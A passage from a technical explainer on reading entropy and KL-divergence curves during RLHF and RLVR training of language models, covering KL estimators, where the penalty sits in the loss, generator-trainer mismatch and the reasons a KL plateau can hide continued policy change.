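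Raising the upper clipping bound also keeps entropy up. Under the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, the objective stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.8 to 0.96. The clip therefore holds back rare tokens that led to good results, and raising their probability increases entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing.

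The KL penalty is part of the reward. Once the policy has become more certain than the reference model, the penalty is largest on the tokens whose probability has grown the most, which lowers their advantages and therefore the covariance. Entropy can settle where the penalty and the score balance, even though the score alone would lower entropy further. Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty to the loss in GRPO and got stable entropy but lower accuracy. That loss of accuracy may not occur in RLHF, where the penalty also guards against errors in the reward model.

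Entropy also levels off when the learning signal disappears. In GRPO, a prompt whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong gives every response an advantage of zero, so Cui and colleagues filtered out such prompts. PPO with normalised advantages keeps changing the policy even when the value model predicts everything except noise, because normalisation scales the noise back up to full size. But noise is unrelated to how likely a token was, so the covariance averages zero and entropy stays roughly level. An entropy plateau can therefore coexist with updates of normal size, though this follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

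### A level average over a changing policy

A plateau in token entropy is evidence that the policy is no longer becoming more deterministic, on average, on the prompts in the training batches. This matters because a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt stops learning, since there are no different responses to compare.

A policy can keep changing while its entropy stays flat, because entropy doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability. Two policies with opposite preferences can have the same entropy. In their adaptive-bonus run, Jin and colleagues set the threshold at the policy's entropy before training. Entropy stayed near that level and ended slightly below it, while maths accuracy rose from 20.4 to 45.4 per cent. The entropy curve would have looked much the same if the policy had got worse.

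The curve can also stay flat because opposite changes cancel out in the average. If entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats on half the prompts and rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the other half, the average stays at 0.5. In practice, training does affect some tokens more than others. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after RLVR and found that training mainly altered tokens the model was already uncertain about, while the entropy of the rest hardly changed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a late stage of RLVR in which performance improves only marginally, and suggests that learning continues in that stage at a few uncertain points in the reasoning.

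A change in the success rate can also change average entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones. Suppose failures average 0.6 nats and successes 0.2. If the success rate rises from 25 to 75 per cent, the average over responses falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though entropy within each group hasn't changed. If entropy also rose within both groups, it could cancel that fall and leave the curve flat.

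The entropy curve covers only prompts in the training batches. In the same adaptive-bonus run, which trained only on maths, Jin and colleagues also tested instruction following. Average accuracy rose from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent, but the share of prompts that the policy handled correctly at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80.5 to 69.8 per cent. The policy had become more reliable on some instructions and no longer followed others in any attempt, while its entropy on maths problems was close to its starting value.

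RLHF experiments give another reason not to treat steady or high entropy as a sign of safety. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using a reward model and RLOO, a method that, like GRPO, has no value model. When they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy reward at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, every model over-optimised. Its score rose while its summaries did worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini. With the KL penalty, training at the same rate stayed stable. For the 1-billion-parameter model, entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the over-optimised ones, whereas warnings about entropy collapse associate falling entropy with failure. The runs used a single random seed each, and the link between entropy and over-optimisation is a correlation. PPO would probably show the same weakness, because an entropy reward doesn't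 tie the policy to text that the reward model can judge.

### When token entropy and answers part ways

Token entropy tracks variety in wording, but not necessarily variety in answers. Jin and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences in responses to competition maths problems, and its rank correlation with entropy over training averaged 0.88.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports token entropy and answer entropy for a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. On one maths benchmark, token entropy was 0.087 and answer entropy was 1.641. On another, token entropy was lower, at 0.065, but answer entropy was higher, at 4.878. If the paper uses natural logarithms, these answer entropies correspond to about five and about 130 equally likely answers, respectively. Judging by token entropy alone would therefore misidentify which benchmark had more varied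 answers.

Long responses can reach different conclusions even when entropy per token is low. At 0.065 nats per token, a 2,000-token response still has 130 nats of entropy. However, the comparison is between two sets of problems, so it doesn't show the two measures diverging within a single run.

Evidence from training suggests that it narrows the range of answers a model gives, whether or not those answers are right. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models, before and after RLVR. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original models almost never solved, where the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* looked only at correct responses and sorted them by solution strategy. The range of strategies had shrunk in every trained model for which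 it could report an estimate, although another model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and the prompt sets were limited.

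## How the KL number is computed

The reference KL on the plot is an estimate computed from the responses in the current batch. It compares the policy with a fixed reference model, which the loss and entropy do not, so a plateau in it looks more informative. However, libraries use different formulas for the estimate and average the results in different ways, and some of these choices can flatten the curve by themselves. One common mistake also disables the KL penalty while the plot still looks normal.

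### Three estimators

For a token that the policy has sampled, let $r$ be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators, and libraries still use his names for them:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The first, k1, is the log ratio that PPO's KL penalty adds up over a response. k3 adds $r - 1$ to k1. This term averages zero over samples from the policy, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative, because $\log r$ cannot exceed $r - 1$. k2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the KL divergence.

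In the earlier yes/no example, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is therefore 0.368 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the policy samples "yes" | Value if it samples "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k2 comes out 23 per cent too low here. Its error grows with the distance between the two distributions and can go either way. Schulman tested it on pairs of normal distributions, where it was 0.2 per cent too high at a true KL of 0.005 and 25 per cent too high at 0.5.

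The estimators also differ in noise. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k3. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the difference is much smaller, with about 400 samples needed for k1 and 290 for k3. The choice of estimator therefore matters most for the update KL, which is small, and much less for a reference KL that has grown to several nats.

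In the yes/no example, k3 is slightly noisier than k1, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.66, so Schulman's conclusion that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" doesn't hold for every pair of distributions.

### Negative estimates

A k1 estimate can be negative even though the true KL divergence cannot. A sample's k1 value is negative when the reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does. In a batch of ten samples from the yes/no policy, three "no" answers bring the k1 average to −0.07, and about 7 per cent of batches that size contain three or more. In a batch of 100, the average is negative only if at least 27 answers are "no", which practically never happens. An occasional dip below zero early in a run, when the true KL is still small, is usually noise.

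A KL curve that stays below zero suggests an error. The averages in the table hold only if the samples come from the same distribution whose probabilities the trainer uses in the formula. Suppose the policy gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.31 nats. If the generator uses top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens, it may produce only "yes", and k1 is then −0.41 for every sample.

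With k3, the same error is harder to spot. Every sample gives 0.09, which is far too low but looks like an ordinary KL value. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that, on tokens from the wrong distribution, the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction. Plotting k1 and k3 together is a simple check, because a lasting gap between their averages suggests this error.

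### Removing part of the noise

The trainer can't sum over all responses, but it can sum over all tokens at one position. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this to build what statisticians call a Rao-Blackwellised estimator. For every prefix $y_{<t}$ of a sampled response, it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, and it adds up the results:

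$$\sum_t \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the yes/no example this gives 0.368 for every sample. For longer responses some noise remains because the prefixes are random. The estimate has the right average, can't be negative, and is never noisier than k1. It needs the full next-token distributions of both models, but it doesn't change how the total computation grows with response length and vocabulary size.

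Amini and colleagues compared the new estimator with k1 on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 responses per prompt, and the KL divergence from the starting model was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 with k1 and 0.11 with the new estimator, so the variance fell by roughly half.

They also applied k3 to whole responses, where it did badly, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio $r$ can be enormous over a whole response. A response that is $e^{10}$ times as likely under the reference model as under the policy has a k3 of about 22,000, whereas one with the opposite ratio has a k3 of 9. Libraries commonly compute the estimate for each token and sum the results, which avoids ratios of that size.

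The noise affects training as well as the plot. Amini and colleagues ran RLHF five times with each estimator, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model and RLOO as the algorithm. When they estimated the penalty's gradient with k1, both reward and KL varied widely from run to run, while the new estimator gave consistently high rewards at moderate KL. One flat k1 curve is therefore weak evidence of what another run with the same settings would produce.

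### The right value with the wrong gradient

A trainer plots its KL estimate and also uses it to restrain the policy. Its effect on the policy depends on the estimate's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate itself is accurate.

Standard PPO puts k1 in the reward. The update then weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by its k1, which on average gives the true gradient of the KL divergence. GRPO made it common to put the KL estimate directly in the loss instead. If that estimate is k1, differentiating it leaves only the gradient of $\log \pi$, because the sampled tokens and the reference model's probability are treated as constants. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The KL curve is still plotted, but on average the penalty does not move the policy toward the reference model, whatever the value of β.

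The table below gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit of "yes" in the yes/no example. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimator and placement | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 |
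| k3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 |

k3 in the reward pushes the policy the wrong way. It charges 2.391 for "no" and only 0.143 for "yes", so the policy can reduce the penalty by saying "yes" even more often. k3 in the loss pulls in the right direction, but it follows the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence of the reference model from the policy. k2 in the loss has the right gradient despite its wrong value, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, though even k2's gradient is exact only while the policy is still the one that generated the batch.

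In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO on 7,500 maths problems, using a program to check the answers and setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

With k1 in the loss, training became unstable for both models, and for Llama this happened at every value of β except 0.1. In theory, these runs should have matched runs without a penalty, because the gradient of the k1 term is zero on average. The stable Qwen runs did match them. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term added enough noise to destabilize the other runs. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

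Training was stable with both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward produced better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6.2 per cent on maths tests and 19.1 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 15.9 per cent on maths and 3.7 per cent on the sciences. The ranking was the same when the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on responses from older versions of the policy.

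The gradients should be the same for PPO with a reward model, because the derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, but the effect on quality may differ. In these maths runs, a larger β lowered performance, and in an experiment on code reasoning, training without a KL penalty worked best. A penalty that is logged but has no effect could do much more harm with a learned reward model, because the penalty guards against that model's errors.

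*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a case where the failure was visible on the plot. The runs used diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the KL estimate fell far below zero while the gradient norm grew uncontrollably. k3 also caused gradient spikes, and k2 was the most stable. The experiment applied the estimators to whole responses, where k3's ratio is most likely to become extremely large.

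### How reporting can flatten a curve

Response length has the largest effect on the KL number. Per-token KL is the response-level total divided by the number of tokens, so it can stay flat while the total rises. For example, if the total climbs from 10 to 40 nats while responses grow from 100 to 400 tokens, per-token KL stays at 0.1 nats. This is plausible in RLHF because reward models often score longer answers higher. PPO's KL penalty is proportional to the response-level total, so that is the curve to compare with the score. In TRL, dividing the absolute value of `objective/non_score_reward` by β gives this total.

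Even per-token KL figures can differ, depending on how they are averaged. If one response has 10 nats over 100 tokens and another has 10 nats over 400, averaging the two responses' per-token values gives 0.0625 nats per token, while dividing the total divergence by the total number of tokens gives 0.04. The second method gives long responses more weight.

Smoothing delays changes in the plotted KL. If a dashboard keeps 99 per cent of the previous smoothed value at each update, a sudden rise from 5 to 10 nats takes 69 updates to show as 7.5. A single early spike can also hide later changes by stretching the vertical axis until they look flat.

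Sampling temperature changes the distribution being measured. At TRL's default of 0.7, the yes/no policy answers "yes" 95.8 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. A trainer that applies this temperature to both models' probabilities gets a KL of 0.52 nats instead of 0.37. If it samples at 0.7 but computes probabilities at a temperature of 1, it logs 0.50 with k1 and 0.24 with k3, and neither value matches the KL at either temperature. Low temperatures also make rare tokens rarer in the sample, so the curve responds less to changes in their probability.

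Averaging over prompts can hide differences too, since a batch average of 10 nats may combine prompts at 1 nat with prompts at 40.

### When generation and training disagree

Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. A common pairing is vLLM, which is built for fast generation, and FSDP, which spreads training over several GPUs. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Their low-level code differs and can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after each addition.

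vLLM and the training program usually compute almost the same log-probabilities, but the differences occasionally matter. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which vLLM's most likely token after "The problem states" was "that", while the training program's was a colon followed by a line break. In the paper's runs with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but for a few tokens it came close to 1 nat.

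The size of the gap depends on the number format and the type of model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles. When the generator used 8-bit numbers, the gap was about 0.02 nats per token and added up to 8.9 nats on long responses. With the common 16-bit format BF16, it was below 0.001 nats per token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found values clustered tightly around zero for an ordinary model but many more extreme values for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

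The gap enters the reference KL because the samples come from one program and the probabilities from the other. Let $q$ be the policy as the generator computes it and $p$ the same policy as the trainer computes it. The average k1 is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The curve therefore understates how far the generated text has moved from the reference model. With an 8-bit generator, the shortfall could reach several nats on long responses, as much as the entire reference KL in many runs. In BF16 it would normally be negligible. This is an inference from the formula. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the programs, not its effect on the reference KL. They found that the gap stayed roughly constant throughout training, so it should lower the curve without changing its shape,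 unless response length changes.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on the update KL. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with GRPO, once with vLLM and once with a generator they built to match the training program's probabilities exactly. With the matching generator, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, but the KL estimates k1 and k3 were almost flat over the first 700 steps and close to their values in the run with the matching generator.

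The decline did not show in the curves because the trainer had recomputed the old probabilities itself, so the comparison excluded any difference from vLLM's probabilities. When the team used vLLM's recorded probabilities instead, the reward also fell to about 0.4, but k1 and k3 rose visibly. The same should happen in PPO with a reward model if separate programs generate and train, since PPO uses the same probability ratio. Using one program for both reduces the risk but may not remove it, because even a change in batch size can alter the rounding.

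Matching the programs more closely removes the cause of the problem. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the KL between vLLM and FSDP stayed above zero throughout a BF16 run, and matching the low-level code made the probabilities identical.

A KL estimate can also miss a change in the policy when it is computed on text from an older version. Li and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed for a whole run of 40 updates while the trainer continued to update the policy. In two of three runs with one correction method, accuracy fell below that of the starting model, but KL measured on text from the old weights looked normal. The change was visible in the updated policy's own responses, where about 90 per cent of the divergence from the starting model came from tokens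 that the starting model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14 per cent before accuracy collapsed. Ordinary PPO refreshes the generator after every batch, so it is less prone to this problem than systems that generate and train in parallel.

### What to find out before reading a KL plot

Chen and colleagues report an average reference KL of 0.0084. If that is a per-token average, it would amount to about 1.7 nats over a 200-token response, but if it is the total for a response, the policy had barely moved. To interpret a KL curve, a reader needs to know the unit, the response lengths, and whether the curve shows the reference KL or the update KL.

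To judge whether the KL penalty is keeping the policy close to the reference model, the reader needs to know the penalty coefficient β, which estimator the penalty uses, and whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. The plotted KL may use a different estimator from the penalty. Small movements in the curve are hard to interpret without the batch size and the smoothing setting. The reader also needs to know which program and which version of the policy generated the responses, at what temperature, and which program computed the probabilities.

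Very large KL values are easier to interpret because they usually mean a bug or a broken model, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. If the KL plateaus at a moderate level, an engineer who lacks these details can recompute it from saved checkpoints without much computation. In Amini and colleagues' test, one response to each of 512 prompts was enough to estimate the KL with a standard error of about 2 per cent, even with k1.

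## Why the KL curve goes flat, and how a policy can move while it stays flat

A reference-KL curve can level off for several reasons even when the trainer estimates the KL accurately, and only some of them mean the policy has stopped changing. Other measurements usually help identify the cause.

| Cause of the plateau | Accompanying sign |
|---|---|
| Score and penalty balance | Responses to the same prompt have nearly equal rewards after the KL penalty |
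| A controller adjusts β | β moves while KL stays near its target |
| The learning rate is very small | Update KL is tiny, or shrinks along with the learning rate |
| There is no learning signal | KL stays near zero and the gradient norm is small |
| The reference model moves | KL from the original model keeps growing |

### Score and penalty in balance

For a single prompt, let $s(y)$ be the score of response $y$. PPO with a KL penalty tries to maximise

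$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[s(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best policy, multiply each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{s(y)/\beta}$ and divide by a constant $Z$ that makes the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. This is also the relation behind direct preference optimization (DPO), which, as Çağatan and Akgün explain, uses it to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Substituting it into $J$ cancels the reference probabilities:

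$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Once the policy reaches $\pi^*$, the gradient of the objective is zero, and the reference KL stays flat.

In the earlier yes/no example, the reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If "yes" scores 1, "no" scores 0 and β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.88, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.33 nats. Subtracting each answer's penalty from its score then gives 0.717 for both, so neither has an advantage. An engineer can check for this in a real run by sampling several responses to one prompt and doing the same subtraction for each. If the results differ widely, the policy is not at this optimum. It may still have stopped changing, because a network can't adjust the probability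 of every response independently.

The formula also gives a rough idea of where the plateau should be. Suppose that the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Weighting them by $e^{s/\beta}$ raises the mean score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged, and the KL divergence of the optimum is

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

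With σ = 1, this is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 200 nats at TRL's default β of 0.05. A plateau near 10 nats with the default β is therefore probably not the penalised optimum, and something else is probably keeping the KL there. At 10 nats, the best available policy would have a mean score 4.47 above the reference model's, and one more nat would add about 0.22 to the score but only 0.05 to the penalty.

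This estimate depends on both assumptions. If σ were 0.22 instead of 1, the optimum would be at 10 nats. Assuming a normal distribution is also doubtful so far from the mean, because 200 nats corresponds to an average score 20 standard deviations above the reference model's, and real scores may have a ceiling well below that. In the yes/no example, scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the formula predicts 50 nats at β = 0.05, but the true optimum is 0.69 nats because the policy can do no more than always answer "yes". Similarly, if one in 22,000 of the reference model's responses gets the highest possible score, the optimum at a very small β is near 10 nats.

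A small β also means that penalised reward falls only slightly as the policy moves away from the optimum. According to the formula for $J$, a policy with $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ of 10 nats loses only 0.5 in penalised reward at β = 0.05. Many different policies can therefore have nearly the same `objective/rlhf_reward`.

### A controller that holds KL at a target

Some trainers don't fix β. In a scheme that goes back to Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the engineer chooses a target KL, and a controller raises β when the measured KL is too high and lowers it when it is too low. A simple controller applies this rule after each batch:

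$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + K e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)$$

With $K = 0.1$, β can change by at most 2 per cent per batch, so it needs about 35 batches to double.

A flat KL curve then mainly shows that the controller is working. β shows how strongly the score is pulling the policy away from the reference model. If β keeps rising while KL stays at its target, that pull is growing and the run has not settled. We would expect β to level off if the score and penalty balance at the target. Under the normal approximation with σ = 1, holding the policy at a KL of 10 nats requires a β of about 0.22.

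The PPO settings that Hugging Face lists for TRL include a fixed `kl_coef` but no KL target, so an unmodified TRL run cannot have this kind of plateau.

### Steps too small to see

TRL's linear schedule lowers the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to zero, so the last half of the run accounts for 25 per cent of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last tenth for only 1 per cent. A KL curve will therefore usually flatten towards the end of such a run, whether or not the policy is near an optimum. The update KL shrinks roughly with the square of the learning rate, so at a tenth of the original rate it is about a hundredth of its original size.

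Restarting from a checkpoint on the plateau with a higher, constant learning rate can test whether the learning rate schedule flattened the curve. If KL starts to climb again, the schedule probably caused the plateau.

A constant learning rate can also be too small from the start. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. They then did six reinforcement learning runs on maths problems, using a method related to GRPO. In the four runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, KL was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates, and none of the four clearly improved the model.

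An engineer can't detect this problem from the learning rate alone and has to check how far the policy moved. The same rate of $10^{-6}$ was large enough in Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation runs, where training with a KL penalty worked well.

### No learning signal

The other two runs by Marchenko and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 140 updates. One trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the other on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

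| | GSM8K run | MATH run |
|---|---|---|
| Responses correct early in training | about 30% | about 77% |
| KL, first 20 updates | 0.013 | below 0.001 |
| KL, last 20 updates | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| Gradient norm, first 20 updates | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Gradient norm, last 20 updates | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Test accuracy, before and after | 35.3% and 47.3% | 55.7% and 55.2% |

In the MATH run, a flat KL near zero did mean that the policy barely changed. The gradient norm was small throughout, and accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K changed by less than the standard error. Marchenko and colleagues recommend using KL and the gradient norm together as an early test of whether a run is making progress, since it takes little compute.

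They attribute the failure to groups of responses that were all or nearly all correct, and so gave little or no learning signal. The 77 per cent success rate doesn't establish this by itself. If the model had a 77 per cent chance of solving each problem, only about 12 per cent of groups of eight would be entirely correct. The explanation works only if difficulty was uneven and the model solved many of the problems every time, which is plausible for a model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics. The two runs also started from different checkpoints, and each used a single random seed, so the success rate may not be the only cause.

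The paper gives KL without a unit. If 0.003 is a per-token average, it adds up to about 0.9 nats over a 300-token response, so the policy did move, but slowly.

The GSM8K run also shows that learning can level off while the updates continue. Accuracy was 46.8 per cent after 100 updates and 47.3 per cent after 140, a difference well within the standard error, but the gradient norm was as large at the end as at the beginning.

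PPO with a reward model is less likely to stall in this way. Reward models seldom give two different responses the same score, and normalising the advantages magnifies small differences. If the scores became identical, the KL penalty would be the only systematic signal left in the reward. It would pull the policy back towards the reference model, so the reference KL should fall. A steady KL well above zero is therefore unlikely to result from a missing signal in PPO, although this is an inference from how the reward is built and not an experimental finding.

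### A reference that moves

Some methods replace the reference model during the run, so the KL curve measures distance from a moving point.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward model and a variant of GRPO to train models to summarise forum posts. Each time a fixed number of steps had passed, they reset the reference policy to the current policy. The logged KL drops to zero at each reset, then starts to grow again.

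If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{s/\beta}$. Ackermann and colleagues point out that $i$ stages therefore give the same result as a single run with a penalty of $\beta/i$. With normally distributed scores, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the logged KL is 2 nats at the end of every stage, but the KL from the original model is 2, 8, 18 and 32 nats at the end of the first four. A curve of the logged KL at the end of each stage would be flat even though the policy kept moving further from the original model.

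In practice, resets and a weaker penalty did not lead to the same policy, since the formula for the optimum doesn't determine which policy a finite run will reach. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched the results of resets. With resets, the model's summaries won 78.1 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, against 62.2 per cent with a fixed reference policy. Resets made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where the corresponding figures were 82.0 and 82.5 per cent.

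The policy in the Pythia run also improved after its score had levelled off. Within each stage, the score rose quickly and then stabilised. The gradient norm fell clearly only after that, and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses fell with it. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that training should continue after the score stagnates. This plateau was in the score, not in KL, but the two often plateau together.

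Other methods move the reference continuously. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, the reference model's parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The paper analyses the lag $\delta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$, the gap between the two sets of parameters. If the reward gradient $g$ changes slowly and the penalty isn't too strong, the lag settles at a constant value. In each direction of parameter space it is

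$$\delta = \frac{\alpha g}{1 - \eta + \alpha\beta\lambda}$$

where α is the learning rate and λ measures how sensitive the policy's output is to that direction.

The KL curve is flat when the lag is constant, even if the policy is still moving. Each update of the average moves the reference by $(1-\eta)\delta$, so the lag stays constant only if the policy moves by the same amount. With η = 0.99, the policy covers a distance equal to the whole lag every 100 updates. If it keeps going in the same direction for 1,000 updates, its KL from its starting point is about 100 times the logged value, as long as the approximation behind the formula holds. This is an inference from the paper's equations, since its analysis concerns stability. Its experiments with GRPO confirm that a policy can learn a good deal with such a reference. Average accuracy on seven question-answering sets that required a search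 engine was 34.8 per cent with the moving average and 31.2 per cent for plain GRPO.

With either kind of moving reference, an engineer can measure how far the policy has moved in total by keeping a copy of the original model and computing the KL divergence from that copy.

### The same KL, different policies

Even with a frozen reference, different policies can have the same KL, as the yes/no example showed. In another example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third.

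| Policy | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Reference KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.639 | 0.460 |

The KL divergence between A and B is 1.456 nats, more than three times the distance of either from the reference.

If the policy moved gradually from A to B, the KL curve for this one prompt would dip, because every continuous path between them passes through a policy with a reference KL of 0.405 nats or less. In a batch of many prompts where the switch happens at different times, the dips would be spread out and hard to see.

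Closer to the reference, KL need not dip at all. The policies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both have a reference KL of 0.148 nats, and a policy can move gradually from one to the other without changing its KL or entropy. With three equally likely responses under the reference, such a path exists for KL values up to 0.405 nats. With 1,000, the limit is about 6.2 nats. A language model has far more possible responses than that, so there is normally plenty of room to move at constant KL.

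### Distance and direction

For small changes, a general formula describes this freedom. If $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between the policy's parameters and the reference model's, then

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a change in each parameter or combination of parameters. If $F$ is the identity matrix, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the two sets of parameters, and all policies with the same KL lie on a sphere around the reference model. In general, $F$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. A model with a billion parameters can move in a billion independent directions, and a constant KL restricts only one of them.

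The penalty doesn't prevent movement along this surface. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is approximately $\beta F \Delta\theta$, which is perpendicular to the surface, so the penalty opposes only movement that changes KL.

The formula also limits how far apart two policies on the surface can be. If $\Delta\theta_1$ and $\Delta\theta_2$ both have a reference KL of $K$, the divergence between the two policies is

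$$\text{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) \approx 2K - \Delta\theta_1^\top F\,\Delta\theta_2$$

This ranges from zero, when the policies are identical, to $4K$, when they lie on opposite sides of the reference model. The surface shrinks to a single policy only at $K = 0$. In Marchenko and colleagues' MATH run, where KL reached 0.003, any two snapshots could have been at most about 0.012 apart, in the same unit. When KL is several nats, neither the approximation nor the $4K$ limit holds.

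*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the direction matters, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The experiments trained different sets of layers in Qwen3-8B on translation pairs covering more than 100 languages. This produced models that had moved similar distances from the original but in different directions. The table shows the change in translation quality from four main languages into the others, and the change in the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning.

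| What they trained | KL | Change in translation | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −9.99 | −3.09 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.11 | −6.30 | −7.72 |
| Bottom 4 and top 8 layers | 0.12 | +3.27 | +0.10 |
| Bottom 4 and top 12 layers | 0.13 | +3.69 | −1.04 |

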